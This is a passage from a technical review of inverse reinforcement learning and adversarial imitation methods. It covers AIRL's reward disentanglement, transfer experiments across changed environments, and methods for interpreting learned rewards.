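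Matching states is also a weaker requirement than matching states and actions. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) points out that different policies can have identical state distributions. Bergerault and colleagues give an example with two cooperating players and three states. The expert pair and the learned pair both spend a third of their time in each state, but the experts average a reward of 2/3 per step and the learners average −1, because the reward also depends on the actions. f-IRL avoids this problem when the true reward depends only on the state, since policies with the same state distribution then earn the same return.

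### Adversarial estimation in economics

Economists have used a discriminator to estimate preferences directly. *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation* (Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot, 2020) introduced a method in which the generator is an economic model of how people make decisions. The model simulates choices for a given set of parameters, and a discriminator classifies data as simulated or real. The estimate is the set of parameters that makes the two hardest to tell apart.

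Kaji and colleagues applied the method to saving in old age. Elderly people may save in case they live long or need expensive care, or to leave money to their heirs. The estimates indicate that leaving a bequest is an important reason for saving at all levels of wealth, not only among the rich. *Why Do the Elderly Save?* (2025) uses the same method to study bequest motives through health shocks.

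The precision of the estimates depends on the type of discriminator. With a logistic discriminator and a large sample, they are as precise as those from the simulated method of moments, a standard technique that matches chosen summary statistics of real and simulated data. A sufficiently flexible discriminator makes them as precise as maximum likelihood, provided the economic model is correct. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the discriminator as an optimal moment selector because it finds the informative statistics that a researcher would otherwise choose.

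A one-parameter version of the two-path example shows how the method can recover a reward even when the final discriminator is useless. Suppose we model the agent as soft-optimal, with an unknown reward w at G and a reward of 0 in every other state. When w = 0, the simulated agent goes left half the time, and the best discriminator's objective is −1.21. When w = 2, the simulated runs have the same distribution as the real ones, and the objective falls to 2 log(1/2) = −1.39, the value for guessing. The discriminator now outputs 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but the generator still contains the estimate w = 2. An agent trained on this reward after the exits swap would earn the full 1.76.

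That success depends on the assumption that only G is rewarding. A model that placed the unknown reward in L would also produce an estimate of 2 and fool the discriminator just as completely, but after the swap its agent would head for the dead end.

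## Can a discriminator be built so that it yields a usable reward?

Fu and colleagues' AIRL is the best-known attempt to recover a reusable reward from adversarial training. Like Finn and colleagues' construction, it includes the learner's policy in the discriminator, but it scores individual steps and splits the score into a reward and a shaping term. The reward can then be correct up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment allows suitable transitions between states. If either condition fails, AIRL can imitate the expert perfectly and still produce a reward that trains a new agent to behave wrongly.

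### From whole runs to single steps

Finn and colleagues' discriminator scores a whole run at once. Their paper was theoretical, and Fu and colleagues, who knew of no earlier implementation, built one and called it GAN-GCL (generative adversarial network guided cost learning). It worked only on the simplest of four control tasks. A whole-run discriminator has few examples to learn from. With 50 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, it gets 50 examples instead of the 50,000 a single-step discriminator would get. Fu and colleagues found that the whole-run discriminator overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor learning signal.

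AIRL therefore applies the formula to one step:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)).

Here f is the learned score, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives the action, which the algorithm can look up. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, as in GAIL, but the policy's reward is the discriminator's log-odds, which simplify to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The policy is therefore trained to maximise the total of f plus an entropy bonus at temperature 1, as in Finn and colleagues' method.

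Fu and colleagues also kept samples from the previous 20 rounds as extra examples of learner behaviour. A discriminator trained only against the newest policy can stop penalising the mistakes of earlier policies, and a new policy then has trouble learning from the discriminator's reward.

### A score that repeats the policy

If f can take any value for each state and action, it ends up as the log of the expert's policy, log π_E(a|s). Once the learner matches the expert, the best D is 0.5 everywhere, and the formula gives 0.5 only when exp f equals π, which by then equals π_E.

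In the two-path example, f is −0.13 for turning left at S, −2.13 for turning right, and zero in the other states, where the agent has no choice. As before, this reward ties the expert's preference to the turn rather than the goal, so an agent trained on it after the swap earns only 0.24. An engineer could get the same reward without a discriminator by cloning the expert and taking the logarithm of the clone's action probabilities.

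Fu and colleagues describe this reward as heavily "entangled" with the training environment. It equals the expert's advantage, Q − V, which depends on where each action led during training.

Stopping training before the learner matches the expert doesn't help. Arenz and Neumann show that the best f then has an extra term, the logarithm of how many times as often the expert visits the state as the learner does. With a two-path learner that goes left half the time, the turns already have their final scores of −0.13 and −2.13. The extra term gives L and G 0.57 each, and R and D −1.43 each. After the swap, either path passes through one state worth 0.57 and one worth −1.43, so the state scores have the same total on both paths, and the turn's score again determines which path is preferred.

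### Separating reward from shaping

The repair is to restrict the form of f:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Fu and colleagues train two functions, g and h, together as parts of the discriminator. The function g takes only the current state as input and is meant to be the reward, while h absorbs any potential-based shaping. After training, they keep g and discard h.

This form can still reproduce the expert's log-policy when the dynamics are deterministic. The equations for maximum causal entropy then give

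log π_E(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s),

so setting g to the true reward r and h to the value function V fits perfectly. In the two-path example, V is 2 in L and G, 0 in R and D, and log(e² + 1) = 2.13 at S. The left turn scores 0 + 2 − 2.13 = −0.13, and the right turn scores 0 + 0 − 2.13 = −2.13. Every later step scores zero, as before. The discriminator has lost no accuracy, and g now holds the true reward of 2 in G.

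But g could also be 2 in L and 0 elsewhere. If h is 2 in L, 2.13 at S and 0 in the other states, every step gets the same score as under the true solution, so no discriminator loss can distinguish the two. An agent trained on this g after the swap goes to the dead end.

The learned g depends on the starting point. Suppose g and h are tables that start at zero and learn at the same rate. Gradient descent then finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares, in which g is 1.33 higher in L than in R but only 0.67 higher in G than in D. A new agent trained on this g after the swap goes right in 34 percent of runs, for a true return of 0.68. That is better than the 0.24 from the log-policy reward but worse than the 1.00 from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with the same starting point. The restricted form has moved credit from the turn to states, but much of it is still on the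 wrong states.

### Conditions for recovering the true reward

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, for a given set of dynamics, if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under each of them. Their Theorem 5.1 states when a reward learned in one environment is disentangled for all dynamics. It requires that:

- the true reward depends only on the state;
- the learned reward also depends only on the state;
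- the learned reward makes the expert's behaviour optimal in the training environment;
- the training dynamics link all states.

Under these conditions the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant.

Theorem 5.2 gives a reason for restricting g. If the true reward depends only on the state, then any reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must also depend only on the state. The proof uses an agent that repeatedly goes from a start state to either A, which gives a reward, or B, which gives a penalty, and then back. Moving the reward from A to the action that leads there changes nothing in the original environment. If the two actions then swap destinations, the agent keeps returning to B and its losses grow without limit.

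These theorems concern inverse reinforcement learning in general. A further theorem covers AIRL itself and also requires that the dynamics are deterministic and that f has reached its optimum. Then g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals V plus a constant. Determinism matters because f now depends on the next state. If an action can lead to several next states, log π_E(a|s) is the same for all of them, but g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) usually isn't. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f in that case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

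The linking condition, called decomposability, requires all states to be linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If two state-only rewards both explain the expert, they can differ only by shaping, and the shaping must be the same for every action because neither reward depends on the action. The shaping function must therefore have equal values in states that share a predecessor. If all states are linked, the function has the same value everywhere and adds only a constant to the reward.

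In the two-path example, only L and R are linked. G is not linked to D, L or R, so the shaping function can take any value in G, which lets AIRL move the reward of 2 from G to L.

Letting the agent also wait in any state, with later rewards discounted so that returns stay finite, would supply the links. L could then lead to L or G, R to R or D, and S to S, L or R, which connects all five states. The recordings would also contain the missing evidence, because an expert rewarded in G would move straight through L and wait in G, while one rewarded in L would stay in L. Fu and colleagues mention such self-transitions as one way to satisfy the condition.

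### Tests in changed environments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small, randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions. The agent started in state 1 and earned a reward of 1 for any action taken in state 0. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage when g could also depend on the action. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained a new policy on each reward. The policy trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while the other did only marginally better than choosing actions at random.

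Because the transitions are drawn at random, most states can probably lead to many others, which makes this an easy test of linking. The transitions also fall outside the exact-recovery theorem, which assumes deterministic dynamics, so determinism may matter less in practice than in the proof.

Two harder experiments used continuous control. One used the shifting maze described in the first section. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learns to run and is then tested with its two front legs disabled and shrunken. For AIRL and GAN-GCL, Fu and colleagues held the learned reward fixed and trained a new policy on it in the test environment. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

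| Transferred from training | Shifting maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward, for comparison | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of AIRL, which differ only in whether g takes the action as an input. In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The reward that also depended on the action scored about the same as the copied GAIL policy, as one would expect of a reward that encodes the expert's choices.

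On the disabled ant, the state-only reward produced a new gait. The original ant ran sideways, but the disabled one turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. No other learned reward or policy moved it forward. The policy trained on the state-only reward still scored only 41 percent of what the true reward achieved with the same training algorithm, so the recovered reward was far from equivalent to the true one.

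The GAIL result is weaker evidence than it looks. Fu and colleagues trained a new policy on AIRL's reward in the new environment, but they moved GAIL's policy there without further training. They argued that GAIL's discriminator could not be used to train a new policy because it outputs 0.5 everywhere at the optimum. Real discriminators often stop short of that point, so the experiment shows that a fixed policy transfers badly, but not how badly a new policy trained on GAIL's discriminator would have done.

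Comparing AIRL with GAN-GCL is also a poor test of the shaping term, because GAN-GCL had trouble learning even the original tasks. Its discriminator was a two-layer neural network, whereas AIRL's g was a linear function and only h was a network. Some of AIRL's advantage may come from its linear reward.

### The price of ignoring actions

Fu and colleagues also compared the methods on imitation alone, with 50 demonstrations and no change in the environment.

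| Task | Random policy | GAN-GCL | GAIL | AIRL, states and actions | AIRL, states only | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −654.5 | −261.5 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Ant | −108.1 | 460.6 | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | −11.5 | −10.6 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | −988.4 | −670.7 | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | 1,811.2 |

GAN-GCL, trained on the same number of samples, was barely better than a random policy on Swimmer. AIRL with an unrestricted reward did about as well as GAIL.

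The state-only version, which transferred, did slightly worse than the unrestricted version on three tasks and much worse on Half-Cheetah. On that task its score was about two thirds of the way from a random policy's to the expert's, while the unrestricted version matched the expert. This is possibly because the usual Half-Cheetah reward includes a penalty for large motor commands, which a state-only reward cannot represent. But the usual Ant reward has a similar penalty, and the restriction lowered the score much less there. Someone using AIRL therefore has to decide in advance whether a transferable reward or close imitation matters more.

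### Is AIRL adversarial?

In an ordinary adversarial game, the discriminator stays fixed while the policy improves. Arenz and Neumann point out that AIRL's discriminator contains the policy, so it changes whenever the policy does. An ordinary adversarial learner would maximise the total of f − log π_old, where π_old is the policy that produced the discriminator's latest training samples. AIRL instead maximises the total of f − log π, where π is the policy it is updating. Arenz and Neumann found no known adversarial game with this objective, so the theory of generative adversarial networks may not cover AIRL.

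Arenz and Neumann also dispute the original link to maximum causal entropy. Fu and colleagues argued that the discriminator's gradient matches the likelihood gradient whenever the policy is optimal for the current f. Arenz and Neumann reply that the policy must also match the expert. This happens only once training has succeeded, so the equality doesn't show that the algorithm will reach that point.

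The problem appears at the first update in the two-path example if f starts at zero everywhere. A policy that goes left half the time is then soft-optimal, so Fu and colleagues' condition holds. D is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 for either turn, and the gradient for the left turn's score is 0.881 × 0.33 − 0.5 × 0.67 = −0.04, whereas the likelihood gradient is +0.38. AIRL therefore starts by lowering the score of the turn that the expert prefers, although it lowers the right turn's score faster, with a gradient of −0.29.

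Arenz and Neumann offer a different justification. When the discriminator is accurate, f plus the entropy bonus equals the corrected reward from the previous section, which they derive from an upper bound on the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner and the expert. Their guarantee for that reward holds for policy updates of any size, so they conclude that AIRL is "better viewed as a non-adversarial method" and has stronger convergence guarantees than GAIL.

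The two-path example suggests that the guarantee is too strong for AIRL as used in practice. The corrected reward in the previous section worked because it scored each run once. AIRL scores every step, so when the learner goes left too rarely, the scores of L and G both rise, but the entropy bonus for the turn counts only once. For a learner that goes left half the time, the scores given earlier total 1.01 on the left path and −4.99 on the right. A policy that fully optimises these scores goes left in 99.8 percent of runs. After the next discriminator update it goes left in only 0.2 percent, and the swings keep growing. The proof appears to average the penalty for changing the policy over the steps of a run, but the bound requires the total. The learner does settle at going left in 88.1 percent of runs if the policy updates are small enough, so AIRL seems to require much the same caution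 as GAIL.

### The choice of policy optimiser

Several later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the reinforcement learning algorithm inside the training loop. Some of those studies had used soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience and maximises return plus entropy. On four simulated robots, AIRL learned faster and imitated the expert better with soft actor-critic than with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from fresh experience. With soft actor-critic, AIRL came close to the expert's return.

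Zhang and colleagues tried all four combinations of PPO and soft actor-critic for learning the reward and then training a new policy on it. They tested each on three changes of maze, a disabled ant, and an ant with legs twice as long. When PPO learned the reward and soft actor-critic trained the new policy, the results came close to those from the true reward in all five tests. This combination also worked with rewards saved at six different points late in training. Rewards learned with soft actor-critic did poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy.

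Their explanation is less convincing than the experiments. They derive an extra term in the soft actor-critic reward, the expected log-probability of the next action, which depends on the training dynamics. But the term arises because the derivation assumes that the expert maximises return alone while the learner maximises return plus entropy. If both include entropy, as in Fu and colleagues' proof, the term cancels. Fu and colleagues also used entropy regularisation in the maze, with a weight of 1, and the reward they learned there transferred almost perfectly.

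A follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), gives a different reason. Methods that reuse old experience can correct for the change in policy by weighting each action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. These weights average 1 but vary more as the policies diverge, which makes the updates noisier. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou argue that this noise disrupts reward recovery. However, soft actor-critic doesn't normally use such weights, so this argument doesn't directly explain its failures. The follow-up relies on the same five transfer tests, which are good evidence that the optimiser matters, but why it matters remains unclear.

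### When nobody knows the dynamics

The linking condition is hard to check when the dynamics are unknown. Its original definition also counts two states as linked even when chance, not the agent's action, decides between them, although an expert who cannot influence the outcome reveals nothing about which state is better. Cao and colleagues' condition fixes this by counting two states as linked only when the agent can choose between them.

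Zhang, Liu and colleagues illustrate the gap with a three-state example. From the middle state, the system moves to each of the three with probability 1/3, and it stays in either of the other two once it gets there. Fu and colleagues' definition links all three states, yet the shaping function need not be constant. Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead propose a condition on P, the matrix of transition probabilities between states when the agent follows the optimal policy. The condition requires P − I, where I is the identity matrix, to have a rank one less than the number of states, with a discount factor close to 1. In the example, the rank is 1 instead of the required 2.

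In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues estimate how often an unknown environment would meet this condition. They treat each row of P as a random draw in which every set of probabilities is equally likely. As the number of states grows, P − I has exactly one singular value of zero and the others are close to 1, so the condition holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states matched this result. It also holds when walls rule out some transitions, provided they affect few states. They conclude that AIRL's framework is not what limits transfer.

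The two-path example is a counterexample to this conclusion. If every run finishes in a single end state, there are six states and P − I has rank 5, as the condition requires. Yet a reward of 2 in L still explains the expert as well as a reward of 2 in G. The condition can hold despite this ambiguity because P averages over the expert's actions. Averaging removes the comparison between left and right, which is the only evidence about the reward in the recordings.

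Random matrices are also a poor model of most tasks. They let an agent jump from any state to almost any other in one step, whereas a robot can reach only nearby positions. Even meeting a valid rank condition would not guarantee that a reward transfers in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state example satisfies the correct condition for two experts, but the experts' environments are so similar that a learner with limited data can still mistake the true reward for its opposite.

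## Which learned rewards still work when the environment changes?

A learned reward is most likely to work in a new environment if the demonstrations came from several different environments. A reward learned in only one often does no better than a copied policy. The clearest evidence comes from Villin and colleagues, who ran the same transfer test on both families of methods. They also trained new policies on a reward taken from GAIL, which Fu and colleagues had not done in the original AIRL experiments.

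### One test for both families

Villin and colleagues generated small random problems with 20 states, five actions and runs of 100 steps. In each of 20 repetitions, they built ten training environments with the same reward and different dynamics, and a simulated soft-optimal expert supplied 100 demonstrations. They then tested each method in 1,000 new environments with the same reward. The training dynamics were deterministic and the new ones random, so the change between training and testing was not small.

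The reward recovery methods differed in which environments the expert demonstrated in. One used a single environment, and another went through all ten in turn. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) had proposed choosing the environment where the current reward estimate is likely to do worst. The new active method chooses the environment expected to add the most information. GAIL and behavioural cloning each learned from one environment. RIME, introduced in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022), trains a single policy with several discriminators and demonstrations from several environments.

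Villin and colleagues took each learned reward, including GAIL's, and trained a new policy on it in each new environment. They tested the cloned and RIME policies in the new environments without retraining. The table gives the worst loss across the 1,000 environments, multiplied by 100. Loss is the shortfall from the best achievable total of true reward and entropy bonus, so lower is better. In "uniformly diverse" training sets, all pairs of environments were supposed to differ about equally. In "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some environments resembled each other and others were unlike the rest.

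| Method | Where the expert demonstrated | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward recovery, active | Most informative environment | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward recovery, active after a warm-up | Each in turn, then most informative | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Reward recovery, environment design | Where the current reward looks weakest | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Reward recovery, round-robin | Each in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
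| Reward recovery, one environment | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL, new policy trained on its reward | One | 26.6 | 96.1 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| RIME | Several | 4.9 | 24.5 |

GAIL's score of 96.1 is a loss of 0.96 over 100 steps, or about 0.01 per step. The average reward of a state-action pair in these problems is at most 0.1, so GAIL lost a substantial amount but did not fail completely. The comparison does not include an agent that acts at random, which would have shown how much GAIL learned.

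### Variety mattered more than the format

GAIL's poor result fits the argument that its discriminator loses information about the reward as the learner improves. But Villin and colleagues don't state in their account of the experiments how they turned the discriminator into a reward or when they stopped training it, and both choices can change the result. A reward with the right shape would still do badly at the wrong scale, because it would make the new agent too random or too predictable, and the loss includes the entropy bonus. The result is therefore evidence against one unspecified way of reusing a GAIL discriminator. It also doesn't show how GAIL's own policy would have done if deployed unchanged.

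Reward recovery from one environment did slightly worse than cloning on both kinds of training set, and the differences were much larger than the standard errors. Training a new policy for the new environment is an advantage only if the recovered reward is correct in that environment, and demonstrations from one environment leave much of the reward undetermined.

On the uniformly diverse sets, the number of environments mattered far more than the choice between a reward and a policy. Spreading the demonstrations over the whole set cut the loss of reward recovery from 18.2 to 3.2. Among methods that copy a policy, RIME had a loss of 4.9 and cloning 15.1, but these are different algorithms, so the variety of environments may not explain the whole gap. When the number of environments was roughly equal, recovering a reward instead of copying a policy changed the loss by only two or three points.

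Variety alone helped much less on the arbitrarily diverse sets. Cycling through the ten environments gave a loss of 19.6, about the same as cloning in one of them, and RIME did worse than cloning. Only the methods with a rule for selecting environments did clearly better. When all ten training environments provided the same information about the reward, every method performed about equally well on them.

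Villin and colleagues measured diversity by the second principal angle, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had used to predict transfer from two experts. For the uniformly diverse sets, Villin and colleagues aimed for 45 degrees but report an average of 0.03 radians, less than two degrees. The arbitrarily diverse sets average about 33 degrees. A smaller angle should make transfer harder, yet rewards from the uniformly diverse sets transferred much better. Either the reported figure is wrong, or angles between pairs of environments poorly predict how well rewards learned from ten environments transfer.

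### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

The active method tracks how much information the demonstrations have provided about each direction in which the reward could vary. For each available environment, it calculates how strongly good behaviour there depends on the directions still poorly known. This score is the environment's information gain, and the method takes the next demonstration from the environment with the highest score.

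Suppose nine of ten environments are copies of the original two-path problem and the tenth has its exits swapped. The information gain of each type is 1 divided by the number of demonstrations of that type so far, so the method alternates between the two types. After 100 demonstrations, 50 have come from the swapped environment, compared with ten under round-robin. The true advantage of the right path in the swapped environment is 2, and the estimate is typically off by 0.44, compared with 0.98 under round-robin.

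The theory requires the round-robin warm-up because early reward estimates are too inaccurate to guide the choice. In the experiments, however, the warm-up only did harm. Spending a third of the demonstrations on it raised the loss in the training environments by about 15 percent, and using round-robin throughout roughly tripled the loss.

The active method also takes less computation than environment design, which has to train many extra policies before each choice, because it reuses policies that reward recovery has already trained. An offline version, which picks every environment before seeing any demonstrations, performed almost as well as the active method on the random problems but worse than round-robin in a set of mazes.

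### A bias that more demonstrations cannot remove

Villin and colleagues also proved a bound for environments outside the training set. With one demonstration per round, the loss in a new environment P after n demonstrations is at most of the order

d⋆ d / n + g(P) B²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of reward directions that the training environments jointly reveal, d⋆ is a related measure that accounts for noise in the demonstrations, and B limits the size of the reward. The factor g(P) measures how much good behaviour in P depends on directions that no training environment reveals.

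More demonstrations shrink d⋆d/n but leave g(P)B² unchanged. For example, the value that L and R share cannot be determined from demonstrations in the original and swapped two-path environments, however many there are. Only demonstrations from a suitably different environment could determine it.

The bound explains why variety matters, but it is of little use for predicting the losses in the experiments. The guarantee applies only after a warm-up. With the settings Villin and colleagues used, their formula gives a warm-up of more than ten million demonstrations, but the experiments used 100. The bound as stated also doesn't show a factor that can grow exponentially when the new environment depends on unrevealed directions.

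The proof assumes linear rewards, but this doesn't restrict the experiments because every state-action pair has its own weight, so a weighted sum can represent any reward. In a large problem, an engineer would have to find a short list of suitable features or learn them. A wrong value for the expert's temperature also adds an error that more demonstrations can't remove. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems, including those that need neural network rewards, to future work.

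### Learning from unsolvable mazes

The active method saved the most demonstrations in a test with 100 mazes. Each maze had 49 cells and the same three goals, where the agent earned a reward for waiting. Without a warm-up, the active method needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that round-robin reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. These losses are for the 100 available mazes, so they measure how quickly the method learned but not how well the reward works in unseen mazes.

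About a third of the mazes were unsolvable, and the active method often chose them. When walls block every goal, the simulated soft-optimal expert picks each move with equal probability, which shows that the cells it can reach are all equally rewarding. Kleine Buening and colleagues had instead assumed that an unsolvable maze yields no information. That may be true with human demonstrators, who might give up or keep testing the wall nearest a goal instead of moving at random.

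### Robots with altered bodies

Kleine Buening and colleagues had already tested the value of varied environments on larger problems, using AIRL. Their discriminators for different environments shared one reward function, but each environment had its own shaping function. The shaping functions could then account for differences in dynamics without changing the reward.

Their tests used a continuous maze and three simulated robots. They added walls to the maze and changed gravity and body features for the robots, creating 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing. Every method received 50 demonstrations. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy in the test environments and 100 is the expert's.

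| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL reward, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL reward, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| RIME policy | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 |
| GAIL policy, unchanged | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
| Cloned policy, unchanged | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Demonstrations from several environments improved the AIRL reward on all three robots. Choosing those environments carefully helped in the maze and on Swimmer, but choosing them at random worked about as well on the other two robots. More demonstrations in the same maze barely improved the single-environment reward, which suggests that its main problem was missing information.

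On Swimmer, the GAIL and cloned policies beat every learned reward by a wide margin. The same swimming motion apparently still worked after the changes to gravity and the body, so training a new policy could help little, and an imperfect reward could make the results worse. On Hopper, the AIRL reward from one environment scored the same as the unchanged GAIL policy.

RIME did well only on Hopper. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest this is because their environments differed more than those in RIME's original study. The original study also found that varied demonstrations are not enough on their own. When the learner had demonstrations from three versions of an environment but trained only in the standard version, its policy failed once the dynamics changed.

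### New combinations of bodies and goals

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) lets the goal change as well as the dynamics. The new goal and the new dynamics each appear in the demonstrations, but never together. For example, a robot might have to walk on its front leg when it has demonstrations only of running on its front leg and of walking with both legs.

ConTraIRL trains two neural networks to describe each state. One learns to give similar descriptions to expert states with the same dynamics, whatever the goal, and the other does the same for states with the same goal. Both also learn to describe different stages of the task differently. A state receives a reward for resembling the average expert state with the same dynamics and the average expert state with the same goal, both at the same stage.

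On new combinations for four simulated robots, ConTraIRL achieved 93 to 97 percent of the expert's return, compared with 82 to 86 percent for a version of AIRL adapted to several environments and 76 to 88 percent for RIME. Successor feature matching, which imitates the expert without learning an explicit reward, achieved 88 to 90 percent, so an explicit reward may account for little of ConTraIRL's success. The gap between ConTraIRL and successor feature matching was larger when a simulated robot arm had to feed a person, give them a drink or scratch them without hitting a pillar. ConTraIRL succeeded in 62 percent of these attempts, compared with 31 percent for successor feature matching.

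These results depend on a lot of extra information. The environment provides labels for the dynamics, the goal and the current stage of progress (one of 20), using rules that someone has to write beforehand. The learner also sees a fifth of the states from an expert run in the new combination. With half as many of these states, ConTraIRL's return on HalfCheetah fell from 95 to 53 percent of the expert's, and with none to 4 percent.

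Gui and colleagues also train the policy for the new combination alongside the reward. Their experiments therefore don't show whether someone could train a policy from scratch with the finished reward, as Villin and colleagues did.

### From one source to one target

Sometimes all the expert demonstrations come from one environment, and the only data from the target environment are records of what happened after various actions. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how errors in the learned reward carry over to the target environment. Demonstrations leave one number per state undetermined, so the researchers first assume an "anchor" that supplies it, for example by fixing the reward for giving a patient no treatment.

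The obvious method estimates the reward in the source environment and then plans with it in the target, so any misfit in the estimate carries over to the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. The remaining misfit in the source equations indicates how far off the reward is, and they use this to correct the target equations. Small misfits then largely cancel, although errors in the estimated dynamics remain. They proved bounds on the loss for both methods that hold if the data cover the states that matter in the target.

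Hao and colleagues tested this on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. The source data contained 2,500 expert episodes and the target data 25,000 ordinary ones. Solving the equations jointly cut the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss from acting on the estimates fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. That is probably because a policy depends on how actions compare within a state, and those comparisons can be right even when the values are far off. They did not compare either method with cloning or GAIL, so the experiment doesn't show whether transferring the reward was better than copying the expert.

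The guarantee also depends on the anchor being correct. In the two-path example, suppose the anchor assigns a reward of 0 to going right at S and to the only available action in every other state. The demonstrations then imply a reward of 2 for turning left. An agent trained on these rewards after the exits swap will usually go to the dead end, even if the method estimates the 2 exactly.

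## Can people inspect and check what was learned?

A learned reward is easier to check than a policy if its designers have restricted it to a form people can read, such as a short program or a weighted list of named features. If the reward is a neural network, it may be as opaque as the policy. An inspector may want to read the reward, measure how far it is from a known one, or predict how a policy trained on it will behave, and a method that helps with one of these may not help with the others.

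### The case for reading rewards

Ng and Russell wrote that the reward is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* quotes this claim as one motive for recovering the reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, expect this advantage to grow as agents become more capable. They borrow the example of a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport. The visitor can't predict a single turn but knows where the car will end up. A better driver might take a more complicated route, but the goal would be no harder to describe.

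That argument is about the expert's true reward, but a learned reward can be much more complicated. For example, the reward log π(a|s) explains the demonstrations perfectly but is exactly as hard to read as the policy π.

### Saliency maps

Michaud and colleagues examined learned rewards with saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an input affects a network's output. They trained each reward network to predict the true reward on recordings of an expert, rather than to infer a reward from the expert's behaviour, which should be harder.

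In one test, an agent on a small grid earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in one of two corners. The reward network received images from before and after each step. It needed both to calculate the reward correctly, because the agent hides the goal when it arrives, but a saliency map showed that it relied almost entirely on the later image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave a reward of 1 whenever no goal was visible, and tested this with hand-made images. When they deleted the goal, the output was close to 1 even though the agent hadn't reached it. The output was close to 0 when the agent reached one of two goals on the grid.

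On a grid with a goal in both corners, the network's rewards were badly wrong, yet policies trained on them did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The network gave a reward of about 0 at a goal and slightly less elsewhere, so it still ranked the states correctly.

This is why tools designed for other networks, including game-playing policies, can mislead when applied to rewards. They treat all changes in output as equally important, but doubling every reward changes no decisions, while a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best states can change many. The flaw on the grid could still be disastrous in another environment. If touching some object made the goals disappear, an agent trained on this reward would head for that object.

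The same thing happened with Atari games. In *Seaquest*, the reward network relied mainly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player scores. In *Breakout*, the display changes one step later, so the network had to follow the ball. Hiding the score made the *Seaquest* reward much noisier and left the *Breakout* reward unchanged. But the return of policies trained on these rewards fell by 24 percent in *Seaquest* and 37 percent in *Breakout*, although the maps would suggest a larger fall in *Seaquest*. Some of the fall had other causes, since policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the display.

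### Removing the shaping first

Potential shaping, which changes the reward but not the best policy, can make even a simple reward unreadable. The table shows the true two-path reward and a shaped version of it. The steps from L to D and from R to G are possible only after the exits swap.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S to L | 0 | 2 |
| S to R | 0 | −3 |
| L to G | 0 | −2 |
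| L to D | 0 | 1 |
| R to G | 0 | 3 |
| R to D | 0 | 6 |
| Run ends in G | 2 | 1 |
| Run ends in D | 0 | −4 |

Shaping lowers the total for every run by 1, so agents trained on either column behave identically, before and after the swap. But someone reading the shaped column would probably notice the 6 and conclude that the agent's goal is to go from R to the dead end.

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) convert a reward to a simpler equivalent before people inspect it. They search for the shaping function that makes the result either sparse, with rewards close to zero on most steps, or smooth, with little change from one step to the next. In the table, the smallest possible sum of absolute values is 2. The true reward achieves this minimum, and so does a penalty of 2 for ending in D with zero elsewhere. Both are fair descriptions because every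 run ends in either G or D.

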